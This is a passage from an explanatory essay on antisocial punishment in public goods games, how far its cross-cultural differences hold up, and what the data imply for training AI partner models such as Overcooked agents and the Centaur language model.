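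But the payoffs in the sixteen-city game fit this account poorly. As Thöni points out, a player who spends 1 token to take 3 from someone gains 2 tokens relative to that person and loses 1 relative to each of the other two, so the net gain is zero. In the example at the start, the player who assigned the agent 5 points gained 10 tokens relative to it but lost 5 relative to each of the other two. The account therefore explains punishment only by players who care more about beating one particular rival, or about coming first, than about their standing against the others.

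In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) gave 80 players in Hungary fixed prizes according to their final rank, with a much larger one for the winner, and let them see each other's balances throughout. Players who had fallen behind punished more, and the difference was significant in the last two of the five rounds with punishment. How much players had contributed or been punished in the previous round had no detectable effect on how much they punished. The threat of punishment did not raise contributions. People will evidently use punishment to compete when the prizes reward it, but most public goods games have no such prizes.

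If players only wanted to get ahead of others, they would stop punishing once it cost them as much as it cost the target. Sylwester and colleagues review experiments with conflicting results. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment disappeared when the costs were equal. In an experiment with Dutch speakers around the world, it made up 28% of all acts of punishment when punishing was cheap, around 20% when the costs were equal, and 13% even when punishers lost three times as much as their targets. The Prague students also punished inefficiently by targeting top contributors. Each penalty mark took a tenth of the target's earnings, and top contributors earned the least, so doing the same damage to them cost about 1.5 times as much as doing it to a low contributor.

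### Inequality aversion

Many models of fairness assume that people dislike unequal earnings. It seems odd that this could lead anyone to punish a contributor, who earns less than a free rider, but Thöni showed that it can. The analysis uses a standard model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which player $i$, with final earnings $x_i$ in a group of $n$, has utility

$$u_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

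Here $\alpha_i$ is how much the player dislikes having less than others, and $\beta_i$ is how much the player dislikes having more.

Suppose three players have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to a shared project pays 0.5 to each of them. Anna and Ben contribute everything and Carl contributes nothing, so Anna and Ben end up with 20 tokens each and Carl with 40. Anna strongly dislikes being behind ($\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 0.6$), while the others care only about money. She could spend 10 tokens to take 30 from Carl, leaving them both with 10, but Ben would still have 20 and her utility would be −10. She does better by spending all 20 of her tokens to take 40 from Carl and 20 from Ben, which leaves everyone with nothing and her utility at 0. Ben contributed as much as she did, so this is antisocial punishment. Anna punishes him only because he spent nothing on punishing Carl and would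 otherwise end up ahead of her.

Under the model, a player who has the highest earnings in the group before punishment should not punish anyone. A player who punishes a contributor should also punish a richer player in the same round, because the only reason to punish the contributor is to avoid falling behind them while punishing the richer player.

Thöni checked the conditions against several datasets, and most antisocial punishment violated them. In a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter, 120 players made 720 sets of punishment decisions. Antisocial punishment occurred in 105 of them, and in 79 of those (75%) the player punished no free rider. In the one-shot games from Russia and Switzerland, the same was true of 43 out of 60 cases (72%).

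The results from the sixteen cities were similar. Of the cases with antisocial punishment, 75.5% involved no punishment of a free rider, ranging from 57.7% in Riyadh to 93.3% in Boston. In 14 of the 16 cities, players did more antisocial punishment when they were top earners than at other times. In Athens, top earners took an average of 4.03 tokens from each player who earned no more than they did, compared with 0.86 for everyone else. The pattern was similar in the last round, when punishment could no longer influence future behavior.

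Thöni looked at single rounds and found that many antisocial acts occurred on their own. The Haifa researchers classified players over the whole game and found few who punished only contributors. Both findings can hold because the same person may punish a free rider in one round and a contributor in another.

Inequality aversion may still explain some punishment of free riders. Thöni considers revenge a more likely motive for antisocial punishment, along with enjoyment of destroying other people's earnings, which top earners can best afford to do.

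### Distrust of outsiders

Distrust of outsiders is the explanation with the weakest evidence, which comes from the correlation with collectivism across the sixteen pools. This explanation applies only if players see the others as outsiders. They could then be suspicious of the others' generosity and punish them in the first round, or take special offense at being punished by them and retaliate. A better test would randomly tell some players that their partners were from their own community and others that their partners were outsiders, while keeping the partners' contributions the same.

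### What a partner model would need to know

The motives call for different inputs, and an agent in an anonymous game can observe only some of them.

| Motive | What the model needs | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Punishment the partner has received, and whom the partner suspects | The points the agent assigned, and perhaps each player's total |
| Resentment | How much more others give than the partner does, and how common cooperation is | Contributions, after each round |
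| Conformity | What the partner thinks people usually give | Past contributions, but nothing in the first round |
| Rank | Everyone's earnings, the price of punishment, the group size and any prizes for rank | The rules, and earnings before punishment |
| Inequality aversion | Everyone's earnings, and whom the partner expects others to punish | Earnings before punishment, but not expectations |
| Distrust of outsiders | Whether the partner sees the others as outsiders | Nothing, unless players know each other's identities |

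If the multiplier on punishment is random, the model also needs to know how much it varies.

A model that uses only the current round's contributions can represent resentment but not revenge, which requires a memory of earlier punishment. Even with that memory, ordinary data will often fit both motives, because a low contributor who was punished in one round and punishes the top contributor in the next could be acting on either. Low contributors who have not yet been punished are more informative, because if they punish the top contributor, they cannot be avenging an earlier punishment.

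## How well the differences between societies hold up

An AI agent whose partner model includes the right motives would still need data on how common each one is in a given place. Most of that evidence comes from the 2008 experiment, so it matters whether other studies agree with it. Those studies bear on two separate claims, that some societies cooperate more than others and that people in some societies punish contributors more. In the 2008 data, the second difference sometimes appeared without the first. Students in Muscat and St. Gallen gave almost the same amount without punishment, but those in Muscat punished contributors far more.

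### Differences in cooperation

The largest review of cooperation experiments, *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022), found very little variation between societies after adjusting for ten characteristics of the studies. It combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies in which people decided whether to cooperate with strangers at a cost to themselves. Cultural groupings explained none of the variation between societies, and neither did the rule of law, trust, collectivism or any other factor the researchers tested. They suggested that earlier research may have exaggerated the differences.

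Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, after giving people in 125 countries the same decision. They added a two-player game to the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, and 50,339 people in nationally representative samples took part. In the American version, each player could take either $100 or $70. If a player and an anonymous partner from the same country both took $70, a charity that fights global warming received $400.

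Worldwide, 69% of people chose the smaller amount. The share ranged from 28% in Egypt to 91–92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Andre and colleagues compared every pair of countries and found that 63% of the pairs differed significantly. The spread between countries was four times as large as chance would produce.

A review of 1,506 studies may have missed differences between societies because of the samples and games in those studies. Andre and colleagues point out that about 85% of the studies used students and 80% used Western samples. The games also differed in group size, payment, number of options, and whether players could communicate or punish.

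Comparing studies that used different games can hide a real difference between societies. Suppose players could talk before choosing in one country's studies but not in another's. If the first group cooperates more, the reason could be the country or the conversation, and the reviewers have to estimate the effect of conversation from studies done elsewhere. That estimate will be wrong if talking helps more in some places than in others. Many non-Western societies have few studies, so their averages are imprecise and a real difference can be mistaken for noise. Students in different countries may also resemble each other more than the general populations do.

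Reliance on students is probably the least important of these problems. Andre and colleagues repeated their comparisons using only younger respondents with at least a secondary education. Their measure was still related to vaccination rates, blood donation and results from other cooperation experiments, and still unrelated to the country scores from Spadaro and colleagues' review. Mixed games are a more likely explanation, because the studies that used one game everywhere agree better with each other. Andre and colleagues' measure was positively related to results from an online experiment in 42 countries. It was also related to cooperation in the 2008 experiment, although the two studies share only 13 countries and the relation was significant only for the younger, educated respondents.

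Some of the differences between countries in the 125-country game could have come from how the game was designed and run. A person might have taken the $100 because they cared little about global warming or distrusted the charity. Interviewers mostly telephoned people in rich countries and visited them in poor ones. In 11 countries, the choice was hypothetical because the researchers could not arrange payments.

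The disagreement also depends partly on what counts as a large difference. The countries' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If about 70% of people cooperate overall, differences of that size between countries account for only about 7% of the variation in individual choices (0.12² divided by 0.7 × 0.3). That is not far from the 3.9% that cultural region explained in the 2008 game without punishment. Cooperation rates in Egypt and Sweden differ widely, but for most pairs of countries, knowing where someone lives would do little to improve a partner model's prediction of whether that person will cooperate.

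The 125-country game had no punishment stage. It therefore neither supports nor weakens the claim that people in some societies punish contributors more.

### Whether punishment raises contributions everywhere

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 83 comparisons of games with and without punishment, involving 7,361 participants in 18 societies. To keep the games similar, they included only experiments that followed Fehr and Gächter's design. They measured the effect of punishment on average cooperation in standard deviations, so a value of 1 means an increase of one standard deviation.

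The average effect was 0.77. Studies with weak or null results seemed to be missing from the literature, and adjusting for this lowered the average to 0.57. Effects varied widely by country, as this selection shows.

| Country | Effect of punishment | Number of estimates | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.64 | 1 | 75 |
| China | 1.23 | 1 | 97 |
| Denmark | 1.12 | 1 | 166 |
| Switzerland | 1.04 | 10 | 123 |
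| United States | 0.81 | 15 | 59 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 15 | 59 |
| South Africa | 0.22 | 1 | 34 |
| Ukraine | 0.08 | 1 | 61 |
| Russia | 0.03 | 7 | 57 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.15 | 1 | 107 |
| Greece | −0.16 | 1 | 52 |

Much of this apparently strong confirmation of the 2008 results comes from the 2008 experiment itself. Twelve of the 18 countries have only one estimate, and ten of those estimates come from that experiment. Without it, only eight countries remain: the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Israel, Italy, Russia and South Africa.

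Among these eight, only Russia and South Africa have averages near zero, and the type of game explains part of that. Apart from the 2008 pool in Samara, all participants in those two countries played a single round with strangers. Punishment has less effect in such games because nobody can respond to it. In single-round games with groups of three, the effect was 0.22 in South Africa and about 0.3 in two Swiss samples, so South African players may not be unusual. The Russian estimates from the same kind of game were lower, from −0.17 to 0.18. This is some evidence of a real difference between Russia and Switzerland, although two of the economists behind the 2008 study also ran those games.

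Estimates also vary a lot within countries. British estimates range from −0.79 to 2.24 and Dutch ones from −0.09 to 4.51, and the Dutch range is wider than that of the 18 national averages. Some of these samples were very small and the designs differed, but this variation is a good reason not to read much into a country's position when it rests on one experiment.

Balliet and Van Lange mainly asked whether punishment works better where people trust each other. They measured trust with a survey question on whether most people can be trusted, and found that punishment raised cooperation more in high-trust societies. Trust explained 11% of the variation in the effects of punishment, but it does not reliably predict how well punishment works in a particular country. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Ukraine have almost the same trust score, but punishment worked well in the first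 two and hardly at all in the other two. Saudi Arabia scores higher than all four, and punishment did not work there.

The meta-analysis measures how much contributions rose, but not whom people punished. Punishment could fail to raise contributions because players punish contributors or because free riders ignore it. Studies that record who was punished are therefore more useful for a partner model that has to predict who will punish a generous agent.

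### Who gets punished in other experiments

In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Joseph Henrich and a large team compared costly punishment in small-scale societies. In all 15 populations, some people were willing to pay to punish unequal treatment, but the amount varied widely. Gächter and colleagues report that much of the variation in the bargaining games typical of this research correlated with how much people depended on markets, how large their communities were, whether they followed a world religion and how much their livelihoods, such as whale hunting, required cooperation.

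The willingness to punish differs between societies, and not only among students like those in the 2008 study. But these games do not show who would punish the largest contributor to a group project. The explanations may also not carry over to large countries, because Balliet and Van Lange found no relation across their 18 societies between the effect of punishment and either market competitiveness or religious attendance.

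*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* directly compares the United States and India. The researchers recruited participants in November 2014 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One player chose whether to take $0.20 from another, who could then pay $0.10 to reduce the first player's earnings by $0.30. Punishing a partner who had taken nothing counted as antisocial. Each pair played only once, so nobody had an earlier punishment to avenge.

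Such punishment was about ten times as common among the 176 Indian players as among the 962 American ones. The researchers then reanalyzed an earlier dataset and found the same pattern, with 16% of Indian players and 3% of American players punishing partners who had not stolen.

The result fits the civic-norms explanation from the 2008 study. On the same survey questions, India scored 6.84, lower than any country in that study, while the United States scored 8.73. The 2008 study did not include India, so this is a new test of the explanation, though it adds only one country.

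But Indian players also punished thieves more. When stealing left the victim poorer than the thief, 50% of Indian victims and 27% of American victims punished it. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* acknowledges that the antisocial punishment may be a by-product of Indian players being readier to punish in general. The experiment also does not show how Indian players would treat an agent that contributes a lot, because declining to steal is different from giving generously.

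*The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) compares two similar societies, the United States and the United Kingdom, with two that are culturally distant from them, Morocco and Turkey. The analysis covers 360 students who played a public goods game in groups of four, with a single round of punishment. Because of the 2008 results, the researchers expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, but they found almost none there and slightly more in the United States and the United Kingdom.

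The 2008 students in Istanbul ranked sixth of the 16 pools for antisocial punishment. Weber and colleagues' game had a single round, which prevents revenge for earlier rounds and may explain some of the contrast, but the single-round games in Russia produced substantial antisocial punishment. Punishment was also less effective in Weber and colleagues' game, where each unit spent took 2 units from the target instead of 3. No one has run both versions with the same population, so we can't tell how much either change mattered.

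Contributions and expectations did differ between the societies. With punishment available, British students gave an average of 10.4 tokens out of 20 and American students 8.1, compared with about 5.4 in both Morocco and Turkey. Weber and colleagues found that American and British students also expected higher contributions from others and were more likely to expect free riders to be punished. They overestimated how much punishment there would be. A partner model could therefore be right about who punishes in Turkey and still badly overestimate what Turkish players contribute.

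No experiment from 2020 to 2026 appears to match the breadth of the 2008 study. The largest recent project on punishment, with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories, repeated a 2006 experiment in which people could choose between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. According to *Examining how cooperation benefits from peer-punishment* (2023), a report on the work of Sergio Lo Iacono and colleagues, the results in two locations were weaker than in the original but still favored the groups with punishment. The researchers limited their conclusion to Europe. Otto (2026) still relies on experiments published between 2006 and 2013 for the claim that cultural background explains much of how people cooperate across countries.

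### When the lowest contribution decides the result

Antisocial punishment can also disappear in the same population when the rules change. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran two games with students in Valencia, Spain. They chose southern Europe because punishment had often failed to raise contributions there. An earlier experiment in Granada, for example, had found as much antisocial punishment as in Greece or Turkey.

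Sixty students played a standard public goods game in fixed groups of four. Each had 50 tokens per round, and every contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to each member. Another 56 students played a game in which only the group's lowest contribution counted. An irrigation channel with one blocked stretch works in much the same way, because extra repairs elsewhere do not get the water through. If $c_i$ is what player $i$ contributes, earnings before punishment are

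$$\text{standard: } 50 - c_i + 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j \qquad\qquad \text{lowest counts: } 50 - c_i + 2\min_j c_j$$

In both games, everyone earns 100 tokens if all four players contribute everything. Suppose instead that one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute 50 each. In the standard game, the free rider earns 125 tokens and the others earn 75 each. In the second game, the low contributor keeps 50 tokens and the others get nothing. The low contributor in the second game therefore loses 50 tokens while making the others lose 100 each, so the low contribution may come from caution or a wrong guess about the others rather than greed.

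Each group played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. In the standard game, punishment did little to increase cooperation and players often punished contributors, as in earlier experiments in the region. In the game where only the lowest contribution counted, players punished less overall and rarely punished contributors. Low contributors did not retaliate, and they raised their contributions much more than low contributors in the standard game. High contributors did not cut theirs, even though the extra tokens were wasted. Contributions rose substantially and the groups ended up better off.

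Fatas and Mateu ran both games in only one city, so their results do not show whether the change of rules would shrink the gap between, say, Athens and Boston. But like the noise experiment, the results are a problem for any partner model that gives each population a fixed rate of antisocial punishment. Such a model, fitted to the standard game in Valencia, would have predicted the same rate in the other game, where antisocial punishment hardly occurred.

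Even where people punish contributors, punishment may raise contributions. Fatas and Mateu cite an experiment that found considerable antisocial punishment among Italian players. Yet the only estimate for Italy in Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis is a large positive effect of 1.60, though the margin of error is wide (0.30 to 2.90).

### One city, students only, old data and translation

Each country in the 2008 study except Switzerland is represented by only one city. The little evidence available suggests that cities in the same country tend to resemble each other. Gächter and colleagues report that the two subject pools within each country behaved similarly in single-round games in Russia and Switzerland. In Spain, contributions stayed fairly low in both Valencia and Granada when participants could punish each other.

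People also differ within countries. Weber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in northern Italy expected more cooperation from others than people in the south did. In the 125-country study, richer regions tended to be more cooperative than poorer regions of the same country. Nobody has checked whether the students in Athens or Muscat punished like people elsewhere in Greece or Oman.

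AI agents will also deal with people who are older, poorer or less educated than the students in these experiments. Gächter and colleagues warn that cooperation may vary a lot between social groups in the same society. Fatas and Mateu cite an experiment that found antisocial punishment in a representative sample of the Italian population, so at least in Italy it is not confined to students.

The data are also old. The students in the 2008 study are now around 40 or older, and today's students may play differently. The Turkish results from Weber and colleagues might reflect such a change, but Weber and colleagues also changed the game, so their study cannot separate the two effects.

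Bad translation is a smaller worry, because Weber and colleagues had one person translate the instructions and another translate them back into English to check for differences. But even accurately translated instructions can remind people in different societies of different situations. In one public goods experiment in Kenya, participants called the neutrally worded game "harambee", their word for community work.

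Misunderstanding of the game could matter more. When Andre and colleagues tested their game in six countries, people in some of them had trouble with a version that let players contribute any amount, so the researchers reduced the choice to two options. Hard thinking can also change whom people punish. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had players memorize numbers during a public goods game. Players with longer numbers to remember were more likely to punish contributors, but their punishment of free riders did not change.

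The 2008 pools also differed mainly in how they treated contributors. Part of the difference between cities could have arisen because students in some cities found the instructions or the computers harder to use. There is no direct evidence of this, and university students are less likely than most people to struggle with the rules. In the stealing game, Indian and American players had to answer three questions about the rules correctly before playing, and the two groups still differed.

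### Cultural regions and the WEIRD label

Gächter and colleagues took four of their six cultural regions from a map that places countries by how traditional or secular their values are and by whether people put more weight on security or self-expression. The four are the English-speaking countries, Protestant Europe, the Orthodox and formerly communist countries, and the Confucian countries.

Greece was not on the map, so Gächter and colleagues grouped it with Turkey as "southern Europe" because the two are close on another set of cultural scores. Of 71 countries, only two are closer to Greece than Turkey is on those scores.

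The regions capture real differences, but the evidence that pools in the same region mostly punished alike is weaker than it seems. Southern Europe has only 11 groups in Athens and 16 in Istanbul, so even a sizable difference between the two cities could go undetected. In the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, which have more pools, contributions when punishment was possible differed significantly between cities.

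Dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies works much less well. Athens and Chengdu were exceptions in the 2008 study, and Granada and the Italian samples are further exceptions on the Western side. Outside the West, punishment raised contributions more in South Korea and China than in Switzerland or the United States, and Weber and colleagues found almost no antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey. The division works no better for the highest levels of cooperation, which are found in Taiwan as well as in Sweden and Iceland.

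A continuous measure of cultural distance avoids the crude division, and one based on World Values Survey answers from 80 countries helps somewhat in predicting differences in cooperation. In the 125-country study, pairs of countries that were one standard deviation further apart in culture differed by about 4 percentage points more in their cooperation rates. The measure would not have helped predict punishment in the four-country experiment. It ranks the United Kingdom as the sixth-closest country to the United States, Turkey as the 47th and Morocco as the 59th, yet the small difference in antisocial punishment was in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

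## Whose behaviour partner models learn from

Neither a country's cultural region nor the WEIRD label reliably predicts who punishes whom, so a partner model needs data from people like those the agent will meet. Developers mainly either train a model to imitate recorded players of a game or ask a language model, which learned from text that people wrote, to act as a person would. What the recorded players could do matters as well as who they were, because a model cannot learn how often people punish if the game did not allow punishment.

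### From recorded games to a trained agent

Much of the research on agents that cooperate with people uses *Overcooked*, the cooking game described earlier. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, more than 700 papers have used it to study how agents cope with partners they have never met. Researchers still rely on the recordings that Carroll and colleagues made in 2019, so it matters how that team made them.

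They recorded games played by pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, then discarded those that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone. This left 76 games, between 12 and 17 for each of the five kitchens.

They cloned one human model from each half of the games. A list of 64 numbers described each moment of play, mostly the positions of the partner, the pots and the nearest ingredients relative to the player. The player could move in four directions, wait, or use whatever was in front of them. If $s_t$ describes the kitchen at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what the player did, behaviour cloning looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize

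$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Training adjusts the model to give the recorded actions as high a probability as it can. The models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

The agent first practised with a copy of itself, which Carroll and colleagues gradually replaced with the cloned cook. Each delivered soup was worth 20 points, and the agent learned by trial and error which actions earned the most points with the clone. The researchers then tested the agent with the other clone and with 60 people, again from Mechanical Turk.

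This procedure cannot capture some human behaviour. The clone chooses its action from the current state of the kitchen alone, so it cannot take revenge for something its partner did earlier. Carroll and colleagues point out that real players learn the agent's habits during a game and adjust to them, which the clone cannot do.

The scoring is a bigger obstacle because the two cooks share one score, so neither can take points from the other without losing the same number. A spiteful cook could still get in the way. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, note that a player who stands at the delivery counter can keep the team from scoring at all. This is a bit like punishment in which the punisher loses as much as the target, which some people choose in public goods games.

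Carroll and colleagues' filter is a sensible way to remove players who weren't trying, but it would probably also remove most pairs that spent much of the game blocking each other, because they would have scored too little. Both cooks always have the same score, so the recordings also cannot show anyone giving up points to get ahead of a generous partner.

### The people in the recordings and the tests

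People can take part in these studies by supplying recordings, testing finished agents, or both. Those who only test an agent don't affect what it learned about human partners. Most of the later *Overcooked* studies used people only as testers, including *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), *CooT* (2025), and *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The table shows how many people took part. Prolific is a website where researchers recruit paid participants.

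| Study | Who took part | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Mechanical Turk users | 76 recorded games |
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 Mechanical Turk users | Tests of agents |
| Knott and colleagues | Mechanical Turk users | 118 recorded games in four new kitchens |
| *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 25 Prolific users | Tests of agents |
| Li and colleagues | 130 students in Shanghai | Tests of agents |
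| *CooT* | 36 people, 27 of them men | Tests of agents |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 Prolific users | Tests of agents |

The last study, from November 2026, reports the participants' ages (19 to 72), sex and pay ($11 for about half an hour), but not the countries they lived in. Prolific and Mechanical Turk both have users in many countries, so the platform does not show where participants lived. In the Mechanical Turk experiment on stealing, American and Indian players punished very differently.

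The only clearly non-Western group is Li and colleagues' sample of students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers recruited 148 students and kept 130 after removing incomplete or careless questionnaires. Each student received 50 yuan, plus 5 yuan for every kitchen in which they reached a target score. More than half had never played *Overcooked*.

The agent had practised only with artificial partners, though, so the students' play did not shape it. The "human" in Li and colleagues' simulations was the clone from 2019. Their agent outscored its rivals in all five kitchens when paired with that clone, but when the partners were students, a rival did slightly better in one kitchen, where the two cooks have to circle a counter. That rival always went counterclockwise, and Li and colleagues think the students adapted to it easily by choosing the opposite direction. The best agent in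 that kitchen was therefore different for the clone and the students, but this is poor evidence of a cultural difference, because people anywhere could adapt like this and the clone could not.

Many newer agents don't learn from recordings of people. The agent in the November 2026 study practised with six artificial partners and with earlier, less skilled versions of them. The researchers used human recordings only to build a simulated person for testing, and they reused the 2019 recordings for this. For one kitchen, they trained the simulated person on just three recordings.

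Using artificial partners avoids the question of whom to sample, but those partners had all learned to maximize the shared score, so they had no reason to punish anyone. The agent still predicted the movements of the 73 human players better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored higher with it. The researchers suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. Put another way, the agent predicted people best when they played more like its training partners.

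A more varied set of partners does not necessarily represent more people, either. Knott and colleagues considered cloning each recorded player separately but had too little data from any one person. Instead, they trained 20 clones on the same recordings, varying only the clones' random starting values. Agents that practised with all 20 did better than agents that practised with a single clone, even though the clones did not represent different players.

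Knott and colleagues also wrote tests of how agents handle awkward partners, who might stand still, act at random or block the supply of onions. None of the tests includes a partner who turns against the agent because of something the agent did.

### Participants in robot studies

Research on human-robot interaction also relies on narrow samples. In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) reviewed 827 studies from a leading conference in the field, from 2006 to 2022. Of the 9,977 participants with a reported nationality, 79.2% came from Western countries. Americans alone made up 64%. More than half of the non-Western participants were Japanese, and only 1.7% of all participants were from India, which has over a sixth of the world's population.

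These percentages could be quite inaccurate, because only 74 of the 827 studies reported nationality and only 68 of those gave numbers. A few large American studies could have pushed up the American share. Study locations are a rough check, and they show a similar pattern. Fewer than a third of the studies reported a location, but 74.6% of those locations were in Western countries. Of the 270 studies that gave clear information about education, 239 had highly educated participants.

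In the sixteen-city experiment, students in Oman, Greece, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Belarus and Turkey punished contributors most. Of these six countries, only Russia is among the 34 nationalities that Seaborn and colleagues list, and it had fewer than 100 participants. If the participants whose nationality was not reported followed the same pattern, robotics researchers have learned almost nothing about people from the places where antisocial punishment was most common.

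### A large data set on punishment

There is now a very large set of recorded games in which people could punish. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) had 7,100 people play public goods games under 360 combinations of rules. *Science* published the finished paper in April 2026. The experiment is about six times the size of the sixteen-city one and seven times the size of the replication in seven European laboratories, but it compared rules rather than places, as those two did.

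Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 settings of the game. Groups had 2 to 20 players and played up to 30 rounds. In some games, players could chat, see each other's earnings, reward each other or find out who had punished them. Some games required players to give all their tokens or none. They also varied how much punishment cost and how much damage it did. For each set of rules, they ran one version with punishment and one without.

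They first ran 320 combinations of rules once each to find patterns, then ran 40 new combinations 8 to 12 times each to check whether the patterns held.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens in the first stage and from 74% to 82% in the second. Even without punishment, these players gave more than the students in any of the sixteen cities, perhaps because many of the games allowed chat.

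The effect on earnings was less encouraging. To compare games with different payoffs, Alsobay and colleagues used the measure

$$\frac{E_{\text{group}} - E_{\text{none}}}{E_{\text{full}} - E_{\text{none}}}$$

where $E_{\text{group}}$ is what the group earned, $E_{\text{none}}$ is what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, and $E_{\text{full}}$ is what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything, with no punishment or rewards in either case. In the four-player game from the beginning, these two benchmarks are 20 and 32 tokens per player. If players contribute 18 tokens on average and nobody punishes, each earns 30.8 and the group scores 0.90. If each player also assigns one deduction point and receives one, each earns 26.8 and the score drops to 0.57.

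On average, punishment lowered this score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first stage and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, where the drop was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056). The effect varied widely between games. In the second stage, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under another.

Alsobay and colleagues then trained several statistical models to predict how well a group would do with punishment. The models received the rules of the game and the earnings of groups that played it without punishment. The best was an elastic net, a type of linear regression that shrinks the weights of inputs that do little to improve the prediction. It also accounted for interactions between each pair of game settings.

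Alsobay and colleagues tested the elastic net on the 20 new sets of rules from the second stage. Its typical error was about 31% smaller than that of a baseline that always predicted the average from the first stage. By their measure, it explained 53% of the variation that the baseline left unexplained.

People found this much harder. The researchers gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 laypeople, and each group's average forecast was barely better than the baseline. None of the 553 forecasters beat the elastic net. Its lead over the academics' average forecast could still be partly luck, because there were only 20 cases to predict and the margin of error for the difference just includes zero.

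Whether players could chat was by far the most useful information for the elastic net's predictions. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled it, the model's error grew by 60%. Scrambling whether tokens started in the player's own account or in the group project raised the error by 18%, and scrambling the number of rounds raised it by 11.5%. Scrambling how much damage punishment did relative to its cost made almost no difference.

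Some settings mattered only in combination. For example, longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. This fits the earlier evidence from Valencia and from the experiment with random punishment, where changing the rules also changed the effects of punishment.

Of the 7,100 participants, 6,496 came from Prolific, including everyone in the second stage, and the other 604 came from a selected panel on Mechanical Turk. The article and its methods section name the platforms but not the participants' countries of residence, and leave further details of recruitment to a supplement. Alsobay and colleagues write that they held population characteristics constant and call their participants "the most well-studied population group". That suggests a largely WEIRD sample, though a count by country would be better evidence.

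The elastic net therefore has no input for population. Its predictions for two cities that play by the same rules can differ only if their groups perform differently without punishment, and Boston and Muscat looked much alike on that measure. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of its accuracy is probably optimistic for this reason. They think the effects of rules may differ between populations, which hardly anyone has studied.

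It also predicts a group's earnings rather than who punishes whom, so it is not a partner model. But the researchers have made their data public, including 15,471 punishments, and expect others to use it to train models of human behaviour. A partner model trained on this data could learn a lot about how retaliation depends on the rules and what players can see. It could learn about differences between societies only if the participants came from enough different societies and the data recorded where each person was from.

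In *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release about the *Science* paper, co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warns that games like those in the study are a long way from real settings like recycling or vaccination. Almaatouq advises policymakers to run this kind of experiment in the setting they care about.

### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

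Centaur combines the two ways of getting human behaviour into a model, because it is a language model further trained on recorded choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it to simulate participants in any experiment that can be described in words (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta.

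Centaur's training data consists of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text. Each transcript gives the rules, then lists what one participant saw and chose, step by step. The data covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. During training, Centaur was scored only on its predictions of participants' choices, so it learned to predict what people did rather than how psychologists word their instructions.

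Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices they made (a geometric mean, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods). The average was about 56% for the original Llama and about 57% for the models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

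But the people held back had taken part in the same experiments as the people in the training data. The test therefore shows that Centaur can predict new participants from those experiments, but leaves open whether it can predict people in another society.

Centaur still did better than Llama on tests further from its training data, in which Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option task, or used logic problems of a kind Centaur had never trained on. It also did well on a set of economic games from outside the training data. These results are evidence that Centaur can handle new tasks, but not that it can handle new populations.

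Binz and colleagues write that their data "still has a strong bias towards" WEIRD participants, although it includes some cross-cultural studies. The data mostly covers learning and individual decisions, and they list economic games among the subjects they still want to add. So Centaur has had little opportunity to learn from people who could pay to punish each other.

They would also like future versions to include facts about each participant, such as age, personality and socioeconomic status, which the current data mostly leaves out. A developer could state in Centaur's prompt that a player is a student in Muscat, but Centaur was trained on few examples, if any, of how such descriptions relate to people's choices. Any adjustment it made would have to come mainly from Llama's training text.

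### Language models as stand-ins for people

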